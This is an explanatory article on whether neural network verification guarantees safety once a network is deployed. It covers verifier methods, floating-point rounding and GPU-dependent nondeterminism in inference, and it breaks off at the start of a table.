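# Can neural network verification guarantee safety in deployment?

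## What does a neural network verifier prove?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained neural network behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated set. Testing cannot show this, because a test runs the network on only a finite sample of inputs, and small changes to an input can make an otherwise accurate network give a wrong answer. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a case in which turning a single pixel of a dashboard-camera image green changes the network's classification of a traffic light from red to green. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and a search can fail to find them even where they exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a classifier of handwritten digits that used 200 steps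 of a standard search method and 10 random restarts. The network still correctly classified the worst altered image from this attack as an "eight", but an exhaustive search found an equally small alteration that it classified as a "two".

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has a given property for every input in a set. If it succeeds, it issues a certificate stating that the property holds. Such a certificate is useful to anyone who wants to put a network in an aircraft or a car. But the proof is about the ideal network, which is the network as a mathematical function on real numbers, computed without rounding. The aircraft or car runs the deployed network, which is the same network in a particular number format, on particular software and hardware. The certificate's value in deployment depends on how closely the deployed network follows the ideal one, and on several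 other assumptions behind the proof.

### The statement to prove

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Layer k takes the vector zₖ₋₁ from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights Wₖ, adds a vector of biases bₖ and applies an activation function to each entry. Much of the verification literature uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(v, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

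z₀ = x,  zₖ = ReLU(Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

The last layer usually omits the ReLU. In a classifier, this layer outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Each ReLU has two modes, active (the output equals the input) and inactive (the output is zero). When the mode of every neuron is fixed, the whole network becomes a linear function, and most verification methods use this property.

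The input set D is most often a ball around a reference input x*, written D = {x : ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε}. For an image, this can mean that no pixel changes by more than ε (the ℓ∞ norm), or that the Euclidean length of the whole change is at most ε (the ℓ₂ norm). If the network provably gives the same answer throughout the ball, ε is a certified robustness radius for x*.

Robustness is a condition on margins. A margin is the difference between the score of the predicted class and that of a competing class, and the prediction survives as long as no margin falls below zero. Since a margin is only a subtraction of scores, a verifier can append it to the network as one more linear layer. The statement to prove then takes a standard form:

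∀x ∈ D, f(x) ≥ 0

The property to be proved is that the output f of the extended network is at least zero for every x in D. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that any combination of linear conditions joined by "and" and "or" can be reduced to this form. Verification then means finding the sign of the minimum of f over D. If the minimum is positive, the property holds by that margin. If it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

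Verifiers can also prove properties other than robustness. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. One property was that the network should never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks on which they checked it.

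A verifier can return three answers: proved, refuted or unknown. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the usual definitions, by which a verifier is sound if every property it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true property. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless, and always answering "proved" would make it complete but dangerous. Safety depends on soundness, since an incomplete verifier only fails to certify some true properties. Completeness also assumes unlimited time. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that a complete verifier with a time limit leaves some questions open, just as an incomplete one does.

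### How verifiers find a proof

Deciding the standard statement exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so verifiers differ mainly in how much precision they give up for speed. A network small enough to check by hand makes the differences visible. Take one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x), with x between 0.4 and 0.6

Only one of the two neurons can be positive at a time, so y = |2x − 1|, and its true maximum on this range is 0.2. Suppose the safety property is y ≤ 0.3. In standard form, this means f(x) = 0.3 − y must never go below zero.

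The approach that takes the least computation is interval bound propagation. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits on every neuron's value that hold for all inputs in the set. Here the limits are a lower and an upper number for each neuron. Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r. A linear layer turns the centre into Wμ + b and the radius into |W|r, where |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. A ReLU then acts on the two endpoints. In the example, the input has centre 0.5 and radius 0.1. Both neurons have centre 0 and radius 0.2 before the ReLU, so they lie between 0 and 0.2 after it. Adding the two gives y ≤ 0.4, which is true but too weak to establish y ≤ 0.3, so the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is loose because one neuron reaches 0.2 only at x = 0.6 and the other only at x = 0.4, and separate intervals don't capture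 that connection.

Interval bounds are loose but fast to compute, taking about as much computation as running the network twice. This speed let Gowal and colleagues compute the bounds during training, so that the network learned weights that made them tight. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.3, they reduced the verified error rate from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives the verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified robust.

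Linear-bound methods keep the connection that intervals throw away. They bound each neuron by linear functions of its input, where intervals use only constants. Suppose a neuron's value before the ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0 the neuron is stable: its mode never changes and no approximation is necessary. If l < 0 < u it is unstable, and two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1

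The verifier substitutes these lines backwards from the output, layer by layer, choosing the upper or lower line according to the sign of its coefficient. The result is a linear function of the input that lies below f everywhere in D, and its minimum over a ball has a closed formula. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced this procedure as CROWN and extended it to smooth activations such as the sigmoid. CROWN certified networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. DeepPoly, described in *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks* (2019), grew out of program analysis, and *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) treats CROWN and DeepPoly as equivalent.

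In the example, l = −0.2 and u = 0.2 for both neurons, so the upper line is z/2 + 0.1. Adding the lines for z = 2x − 1 and z = 1 − 2x cancels x and gives y ≤ 0.2, the exact maximum. Linear bounds are rarely exact on real networks. Even in this example, the lower bound depends on the slopes. Slope 1 for one neuron and 0 for the other gives y ≥ −0.2, while equal slopes give the exact bound, y ≥ 0. A refinement called α-CROWN therefore uses gradient descent to search for good slopes. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the proof remains valid during the search, at least in exact arithmetic.

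Exact encodings avoid approximation altogether. Tjeng and colleagues describe each unstable neuron by a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, together with four linear inequalities linking its input z to its output v:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·a, v ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces v = z, and a = 0 forces v = 0, so the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly. The verifier adds the negation of the property (here y > 0.3) and passes the system to a mixed-integer programming solver. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. Tjeng and colleagues used this method on an MNIST classifier, allowing pixel changes of up to 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest.

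Katz and colleagues instead obtained the same kind of exact answer by extending the simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear constraints. Their version lets a candidate solution temporarily violate some ReLUs and repairs the violations one at a time. If a ReLU is repeatedly violated, the algorithm splits it into its active and inactive cases. In the worst case, n ReLUs produce 2ⁿ cases. On the ACAS Xu networks, the search often needed far fewer cases, because after it split about a tenth of the ReLUs, tighter bounds determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

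Most of this fits one scheme, branch and bound, as Bunel and colleagues showed. It runs as follows.

1. Compute a cheap lower bound on f over the whole input set. If the bound is at least zero, stop: the property holds.
2. Otherwise look for a concrete input with f(x) < 0. If one turns up, stop: the property fails.
3. Otherwise split the problem in two, either by cutting the input set or by fixing an unstable ReLU to one of its modes, and treat each part in the same way.

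With branch and bound, even the crude interval method can prove that y ≤ 0.3 in the example. The verifier splits the problem into two cases by the sign of 2x − 1. If 2x − 1 ≥ 0, x lies between 0.5 and 0.6, the second neuron is inactive, and y = 2x − 1 ≤ 0.2. If 2x − 1 < 0, x lies between 0.4 and 0.5, the first neuron is inactive, and y = 1 − 2x ≤ 0.2. Both cases therefore satisfy y ≤ 0.3.

That calculation works because the condition on the first neuron became a condition on x, which then restricted the second neuron. Ordinary bound propagation cannot pass such a condition along, so it would still assign the second neuron its full range. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) fixed this by adding one adjustable multiplier for each split, so that fast linear bounds take the splits into account. With the splits enforced, the method is complete, because a problem with no unstable ReLUs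 left is linear. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) reports success with splitting on ReLUs for high-dimensional inputs such as images. The leading tools now mix the families. For example, α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound and uses a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks. It won the field's 2025 competition, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

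Lipschitz-based certification takes another approach and never examines individual neurons. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, combined this constant with the margin to obtain a certificate. In the version that Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses, L bounds how fast a margin can change, and the network is robust at x* if every margin there satisfies

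margin > L·ε

Once L is known, the check takes milliseconds per input. Finding a tight L is harder. Certifiers derive it from the spectral norm of each weight matrix (the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector). In the example these norms are 2√2 and √2, so their product gives L = 4, although the true slope of y never exceeds 2. At x = 0.5 the slack f is 0.3. With L = 4, f must exceed 0.4, so the check fails; with L = 2, f would only have to exceed 0.2, and the check would pass. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks built to have a small constant, warns against judging robustness from the scores alone. An ordinary network may have a much larger margin at an input than one of these networks and still lose it within a far shorter distance, so a large margin means little without a known, small L.

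### Floating-point arithmetic

Every calculation so far treated numbers as exact. A deployed network almost always uses floating-point arithmetic, which stores each value as a significand with a fixed number of binary digits, multiplied by a power of two. The significand has 24 digits in the 32-bit format and 53 in the 64-bit format. When the exact result of an operation does not fit, the computer rounds it, usually to the nearest value the format can represent.

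The unit roundoff u bounds the relative error from one rounding. With p significant binary digits and rounding to nearest, u = 2⁻ᵖ, which is 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) in the 32-bit format and 2⁻⁵³ (about 10⁻¹⁶) in the 64-bit format. Unless the result is too large or too close to zero for the format, each operation returns the exact answer times (1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ u.

A relative error that is tiny at one step can grow to 100% by the end. Szász and colleagues give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1. Just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, the 32-bit format can represent only every second whole number, so the sum 16,777,217 falls halfway between two representable numbers. The rule for ties rounds it down to 16,777,216, and the subtraction gives 0. The 64-bit format can represent the sum exactly, so it gives the correct answer of 1.

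The order of the operations matters as well. Rearranged as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, the same three terms give 1 even in 32 bits. Floating-point addition is not associative: (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Each neuron in a network computes a long sum of products, so adding the terms in a different order can change the function the deployed network computes, although it would not change the ideal network's function.

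### What a certificate takes for granted

A certificate guarantees a deployed system's safety only if five assumptions hold. These concern the network's arithmetic, the verifier's correctness, the input set, the property and the model of the system's surroundings.

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, while the deployed network rounds its results. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, treat this mismatch as part of what they call the implementation gap, the difference between the object a verifier analyses and the program that runs. A verifier typically reads the network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format, so the proof covers the translated network. Most publications apply the proof to the original without saying so. The file does not fix the order of operations, and the format's documentation describes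 convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence with no formula. Much of what determines the output therefore depends on the execution environment, meaning all the hardware and software details that can affect the output, including the number format and the order of operations. A certificate that holds for every output the deployed network can produce in that environment would need what Szász and colleagues call practical soundness, which is stricter than soundness for the ideal network.

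The verifier itself must also be correct, and it too is a program that usually computes in floating point. LeCates and Wu state that their tool's guarantees, like those of other leading tools, hold only "modulo floating-point rounding". Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error in their solver but conceded that this did not guarantee soundness. Rounding can produce false certificates. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network with two weights, one tiny and positive, the other its negative. An earlier, unverified certifier rounded the network's Lipschitz constants to 0 and then certified every output against changes of any size. This was wrong because the two scores are equal at input 0, so even a tiny change to the input determines the class.

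One remedy is to write a certifier and prove it correct, as the same work does. Another is to have the verifier output a proof that a much simpler program can check. Cordeiro and colleagues report two such checkers, one that itself uses floating point and a slower but more trustworthy one that uses exact arithmetic.

People choose the input set. A certificate for the ball around one photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover photographs outside the ball, and nobody has a precise mathematical description of all the images a camera will record on the road. Cordeiro and colleagues note that people usually use a collection of small regions around known data instead. The set can also be too large. If a system encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, verifiers commonly allow the whole interval from 0 to 1, including values such as 0.97 that mean nothing in the application. A proof for the whole interval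 is still valid for 0 and 1, but a counterexample at 0.97 would be a false alarm.

A proven property may not capture what people mean by safety. Local robustness guarantees that a network's answer does not change, but not that it is right, so a network can robustly mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Even careful engineers write properties that they later withdraw. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory.

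Finally, safety also depends on the system around the network. Cordeiro and colleagues divide a guarantee for a complete system into three proofs. The first shows that the network has the stated property. The second shows that any network with that property behaves correctly once the system converts real quantities into its input numbers and its output numbers back into decisions. The third shows that any component that behaves this way makes the whole system safe. A neural network verifier supplies only the first proof, which for ACAS Xu relates five input numbers to five scores. The rest of the argument must cover how accurately the sensors measure the intruder's position, how quickly the aircraft responds to an advisory, and how each turn changes the geometry of the encounter and therefore the next inputs.

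## Why does one network give different outputs on different machines?

A deployed network can give many outputs for the same input, where the ideal network gives exactly one, because its output also depends on the execution environment. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) reports tests of trained image classifiers on 75 hardware platforms, 64 using ordinary processors (CPUs) and 11 using graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large networks. Although the software version, weights and images stayed the same, a single model and image produced up to 26 different vectors of class probabilities.

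The differences come from rounding. Machines keep different numbers of digits, round at different points in a calculation and add the same terms in different orders. The engineer who deploys a network makes few of these choices directly, because most are built into the libraries, compiler and chip.

### Where the arithmetic differs

The number format sets the size of each rounding error. Four formats are common on current GPUs:

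| Format | Significant binary digits | Unit roundoff | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32-bit) | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| TF32 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 (16-bit) | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 65,504 |
| BF16 (16-bit) | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 4 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

BF16 is the usual default for language models. GPUs generally add up products in 32 bits and round to BF16 when they store the result, and this rounding can magnify a small discrepancy. If two machines' 32-bit sums differ only in the last digit but lie on opposite sides of a BF16 rounding boundary, the stored values differ by a full BF16 step, which is 0.4% to 0.8% of the value.

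Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that recent NVIDIA GPUs typically carry out nominal 32-bit (FP32) matrix multiplications in TF32, which first rounds the inputs to 11 significant bits. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, has a setting that turns this off, but the setting does not affect GPU code written with a separate tool called Triton. An error analysis that assumed u = 2⁻²⁴ would then understate the unit roundoff by a factor of about 8,000.

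The order of additions varies because parallel hardware divides a long sum among many units, and each way of dividing the terms gives a different order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a small demonstration in which adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, although their exact sum is zero.

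On CPUs, Schlögl and colleagues traced most of the differences to vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. A 256-bit instruction handles eight 32-bit numbers and a 512-bit instruction handles sixteen, so they produce different partial sums. The number of cores also matters, because as more cores share the work, each core's part eventually becomes too small to fill a wide instruction. Five generations of Intel processors gave three different results with two cores, but a single result with sixteen.

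On a GPU, the order of addition depends mainly on the kernel, the program that carries out one operation across many cores. For a sum of 4,096 products, one kernel may compute the whole sum on one core, while another splits it into four segments and adds the subtotals. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, contains many kernels for the same multiplication and chooses one based on the shapes of the matrices and the GPU model. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found no obvious pattern in these choices and had to catalogue them shape by shape. Convolution can vary even more, because a library can compute it as a matrix multiplication, through a Fourier transform, or by Winograd's method, which uses fewer multiplications. All three give the same result in exact arithmetic, but the Fourier and Winograd methods round at additional points.

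Batch size affects which kernel runs because it changes the shapes of the matrices. A server usually processes several requests together as a batch, and each request adds rows to the matrices. A large batch has enough sums for every core to compute whole ones, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, and fast kernels avoid this by splitting each sum between cores. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The gap is this large partly because the test adds terms of up to a million that largely cancel, but in exact arithmetic the other rows would not affect the result.

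With atomic additions, the order isn't fixed until the program runs. Each core adds its subtotal to a shared memory location as soon as it finishes. The hardware guarantees that every subtotal is included, but not the order in which they are added.

A fused multiply-add computes a × b + c and rounds once, while separate instructions round the product and then the sum. With three decimal digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0 if the product 1.0201 is first rounded to 1.02, while the fused version gives the correct 0.0001. The compiler often decides which version runs. Cankaya found that NVIDIA's compiler had fused a multiplication and an addition from separate functions in a common kernel for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to each other. Functions such as exponentials and sines can also give different results, because the floating-point standard does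 not prescribe how to round them. NVIDIA's special units for fast exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots can differ from the correctly rounded result by up to two units in the last digit.

Tensor cores, the units in NVIDIA GPUs that multiply small matrices, follow arithmetic rules that NVIDIA has not fully published. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out these rules by feeding the units specially built matrices. In the FP16 operation they studied, a tensor core adds 16 products to a running total. It aligns the terms to the largest one and cuts off the digits that do not fit, instead of rounding to the nearest value as standard arithmetic does. The Ampere generation (such as the A100) adds the first eight products to the running total, then adds the other eight to the result, with 24 binary digits of internal precision. The later Hopper generation (such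 as the H100) adds all 16 products and the running total in one step, with 25 binary digits.

These rules can produce different answers from identical inputs. If the first two products are 2²⁰ and −2²⁰, the ninth is 2⁻²⁰, and the rest are zero, the correct sum is 2⁻²⁰. Ampere returns this value because the large terms cancel in the first stage and the small one is kept. Hopper aligns all the terms together, which shifts the small one past the last bit kept, so it returns 0. Badash and colleagues also report a four-term sum that comes to 0.0020 on an A100 and 0 on an L40S, a GPU of the Ada Lovelace generation. But they found the same summation structure in Ampere and Ada Lovelace, so that structure alone does not explain this difference.

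Machines also differ in how they handle very small numbers. In the 32-bit format, nonzero numbers with magnitude below 2⁻¹²⁶ are called subnormal, and they lose significant digits as they get smaller. Some processors and compiler settings replace them with zero for speed, which changes the network's result if it later multiplies the value by a large weight. The tensor cores that Badash and colleagues tested accept subnormal inputs but carry their reduced precision into the sum. In BF16 on Ampere, products smaller than 2⁻¹⁵⁶ have no effect, and the limit on Hopper is slightly lower.

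### Which differences are random?

Most of this variation is not random, although engineers often call all of it "nondeterminism". Variation is random when one machine runs the same program on the same batch twice and the outputs differ. Atomic additions cause this because they add numbers in the order that cores finish, which depends on memory delays, clock speed and temperature. Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model's forward pass (the computation from input to output) typically contains no atomic additions, and a test that repeated one BF16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical bits every time. Cankaya ran a range of language models and found random variation only in some with compressed integer weights. In one of these, Qwen 3 8B, the outputs varied when a kernel with atomic additions unpacked the weights and stopped varying when another kernel unpacked them.

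Random variation can also come from how a framework chooses its algorithms. The image classifiers that Schlögl and colleagues tested varied randomly on GPUs (in 39 of 99 cases) but not on CPUs, and atomic additions were not responsible. TensorFlow, the framework they used, timed each available convolution algorithm once before the first image and kept the fastest. Other activity on the machine could change which one was fastest. In 33 fresh starts on one P100 GPU, TensorFlow chose six different sequences of algorithms, which gave four different outputs. Speed trials can still select different algorithms from run to run. When Cooper and colleagues repeated one such search on a single GPU, the selected kernel changed for one of nine matrix shapes.

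A second kind of variation is deterministic but depends on conditions that the user may not see, such as the batch size or the software version. Thinking Machines Lab calls a kernel batch-invariant if the result for one request stays the same whatever the batch size. Most fast kernels lack this property. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will give the same answers, but a single user can't control the other requests, so to that user the answers vary unpredictably. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) adopts this explanation for SGLang, a popular program for serving language models, and names batch size as the largest source of variation. Batch size may also partly explain a result in *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's service returned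 different texts when they repeated a request with a fixed random seed and a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks its highest-scoring token (a word or part of a word).

Cankaya found that the number of other requests in a batch could change a result, but their content never did. During prompt processing, the effect of batch size disappeared above roughly 4,000 tokens, because the library then used the same kernels for every batch size. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, changed the model's internal values by 1–5%, but moving from 12.8 to 12.9 on the same type of GPU changed nothing.

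Differences between hardware models are deterministic as well. In Cankaya's tests, two A100 cards from different cloud providers produced identical bits, so manufacturing variation plays no part. Cankaya, and separately Badash and colleagues, wrote CPU programs that reproduce the tested GPU computations bit for bit, which would be impossible if the differences were random. The differences are regular enough to identify a platform. Each of the 11 GPU platforms in the study by Schlögl and colleagues produced a distinct output, and *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses such deviations to recognise the hardware and software running a language model.

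This distinction determines how much a practically sound certificate must cover. If the GPU model, software and batch size never change and nothing depends on timing, the deployed network is a single function. If the batch size can range from 1 to 64, there may be up to 64 functions, and the property must hold for each of them. With atomic additions, the property must hold for every order in which the cores could finish.

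### How large are the differences?

The differences in a single operation are usually tiny. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, added a million random 64-bit numbers in two different orders, and the totals differed by two or three parts in 10¹⁵. They then ran PyTorch operations that use atomic additions 10,000 times each on an H100. The average relative difference reached between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, depending on the operation. The measurements support treating the deviations as Gaussian noise for some summation methods, but not for sums made entirely of atomic additions. Engineers often assume Gaussian noise, which would make large deviations easy to rule out statistically.

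In the same study, Shanmugavelu and colleagues measured the effect in a small network that sorts 2,708 scientific papers into seven subjects. With identical weights, repeated runs changed about 12% of the output values, and the average relative difference was 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. Training amplified the variation. When they trained the network 1,000 times with the same recipe and starting point, they got 1,000 different sets of weights, all with similar losses. A certificate for one of these networks therefore does not cover the other 999.

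Yao and colleagues compared an H100 with an RTX 6000, giving each operation the same inputs on both GPUs. The outputs differed by roughly the same amount from the first layer to the last, with occasional spikes. In transformers, the type of network behind language models, measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst case that floating-point theory allows. A proof must still use the worst-case figure, because other inputs could produce larger errors than the ones measured.

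In a complete network, deviations from earlier operations also carry into later ones. Differences in summation order alone could grow this way to the 1–5% that Cankaya measured between CUDA versions. In his experiments, number format and weight compression had the largest effect, followed by the attention kernel and then the GPU model. Batch size and how the work was split across GPUs had smaller effects.

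Implementation errors, as well as rounding, can make two installations of a model disagree. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 silent errors in language-model software, which are faults that produce wrong or degraded output without an error message. About 19% came purely from floating-point effects, and the rest came from the implementation of the framework, the model or the kernels.

### How often does the answer change?

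A numerical deviation changes a network's decision only if it is larger than the margin by which the leading class is ahead. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes this point about medical images. In an example from Schlögl and colleagues, an Intel processor classified a picture of a shirt as "shirt" with confidence 0.98742348, and an AMD processor did so with confidence 0.98742346. For an input that a search had placed almost exactly on the decision boundary, the Intel processor's output was "shirt" with confidence 0.50000011, while the AMD processor's was "coat" with confidence 0.49999996.

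Such label changes were rare on natural images and did not visibly change the classifiers' accuracy. This is only limited reassurance for verification, because a certified region can include inputs where the margin is close to zero, and an attacker can search for them.

Language models change their answers far more often, because they make a new decision at every token and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter model at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

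The variation in that example is harmless, but variation can affect whether an answer is correct. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU model. In BF16, a reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9% across 12 configurations, and the length of its answers varied by up to 9,000 tokens.

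Cooper and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of GPU models. They ran three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four question sets, using an A100, an L40S and an H100, and always took the highest-scoring token. In BF16, the models produced different texts on at least two of the GPUs for between 31% and 100% of the questions in each set, with a median of about 85%. Changing the composition of batches on a single GPU had a smaller effect, altering 6–25% of the texts in ten of the twelve combinations of model and question set and none in the other two.

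The same study explains these rates by comparing margins with deviations. The margin here is the gap between the scores of the two leading tokens, in units called nats; a gap of 0.1 nats means that the leading token is about 10% more probable than its rival. The typical margin was large, between 4 and 19 nats depending on the model. But about 1% of tokens had a margin below 0.1 nats, and changing the GPU shifted the margin by a median of 0.063 nats. For small margins, the share of tokens with a margin below x is roughly ρx, where ρ lies between 0.06 and 0.17. Only a shift in the unfavourable direction can change the token, so a shift of size Δ changes it with a probability of about

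p ≈ ½ρΔ

and a text of L tokens diverges somewhere with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. Taking ρ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.063 gives p ≈ 0.003, or about one token in 300. Over 500 tokens, the probability of at least one change is then about 79%. Cooper and colleagues used the full distributions of margins and shifts, and their predicted rates were typically about 1.5 times the measured ones.

Computing in 32 bits reduced the median shift to between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵ nats, and at most 0.51% of the questions in any set still produced different texts. According to the formula, the probability of a change is proportional to the shift, so making the shift ten times smaller makes changes ten times rarer. Extra digits alone cannot bring the rate to zero, because some tokens will always have a margin smaller than the remaining shift.

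## Does a sound proof about the ideal network hold for the deployed one?

A proof about the ideal network can be correct even though the deployed network violates the property. Szász and colleagues proved this for interval arithmetic and its variants, which keep a verifier sound despite rounding in its own calculations. They then built networks that exploit this difference between the ideal and deployed networks, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

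### Two verification problems

The ideal network has one output, f(x; θ), for each input x, where θ stands for the weights and biases. Szász and colleagues describe the deployed network by a set instead. The set r(x; θ, E) contains every output that the network can produce for input x in execution environment E. A verifier might then try to prove either of two statements:

Ideal: ∀x ∈ D, f(x; θ) ≥ 0

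Deployed: ∀x ∈ D, ∀y ∈ r(x; θ, E), y ≥ 0

As before, D is the input set and the output is a margin. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the ideal network's exact output, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output in r(x; θ, E).

The size of this set depends on how much of the environment the deployer controls. If the deployer fixes everything, including the order of the additions, the set has one element, so the deployed network is an ordinary function, though a different one from f.

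Describing E correctly takes some work because frameworks don't always follow the arithmetic their users expect. Murray ran individual multiplications and additions through TensorFlow and compared the results with correctly rounded ones. In the 32-bit and 64-bit formats, TensorFlow replaced subnormal numbers with zero, and it had no supported way to turn this off.

Neither statement implies the other. An ideal network might violate a property only at x = 1/3, which no binary format can represent, so the deployed network would never receive that input. For safety the opposite case matters more, where the ideal network has the property and the deployed one lacks it. This can happen with quite ordinary functions. SoftSign, an activation function that some networks use in place of the sigmoid, is defined as

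SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

On the real numbers, the function x/(1 + |x|) provably increases with x. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give two inputs for which it decreases in 32-bit arithmetic. It returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. For the second input, 1 + x lies halfway between two representable numbers and rounds up, so the denominator grows by a larger proportion than the numerator. The drop is only one unit in the last binary digit, and it would matter only for a property that the ideal function satisfies by a tiny margin. The counterexample of Szász and colleagues is more serious because its error can be made arbitrarily large.

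### When interval bounds cover the machine's result

A verifier that uses interval arithmetic rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up after each operation, so the exact result stays between them despite the verifier's own rounding. This works whatever the order of the operations, and it makes the method theoretically sound.

The same bounds also cover the deployed network if the verifier uses the same operations as the machine, in the same order and number format. This is because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. When the machine adds two numbers that lie within the verifier's intervals, their exact sum is at least the sum of the two lower limits, so the machine's rounded sum is at least that lower sum rounded down. The same reasoning applies to the upper limits. Each result therefore lies within its interval when the next operation uses it, and so on through to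 the output.

The verifier can also round more coarsely than the machine without losing this guarantee. Every 32-bit number is also a 64-bit number, so 32-bit intervals cover a 64-bit calculation carried out in the same order. But 64-bit intervals may not cover a 32-bit calculation. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, they give the bounds [1, 1], while a machine computing in 32 bits returns 0. The bounds can also miss the machine's result if the verifier rounds less often than the machine, for example by fusing a multiplication and an addition that the machine rounds separately.

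Few verifiers reproduce the machine's calculation. The fast form of interval propagation computes with centres and radii, which the deployed network never does. To reproduce the calculation, a verifier would have to use the same order of additions, which on a GPU depends on the kernel the library selects.

### The counterexample

Let ω = 2⁵³ and use the 64-bit format. In this format ω plays the part that 2²⁴ plays in 32 bits: ω + 1 rounds down to ω, while ω + 2 is exact. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, compares the ways of adding 1, 1 and ω:

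| Order of addition | Machine's result | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
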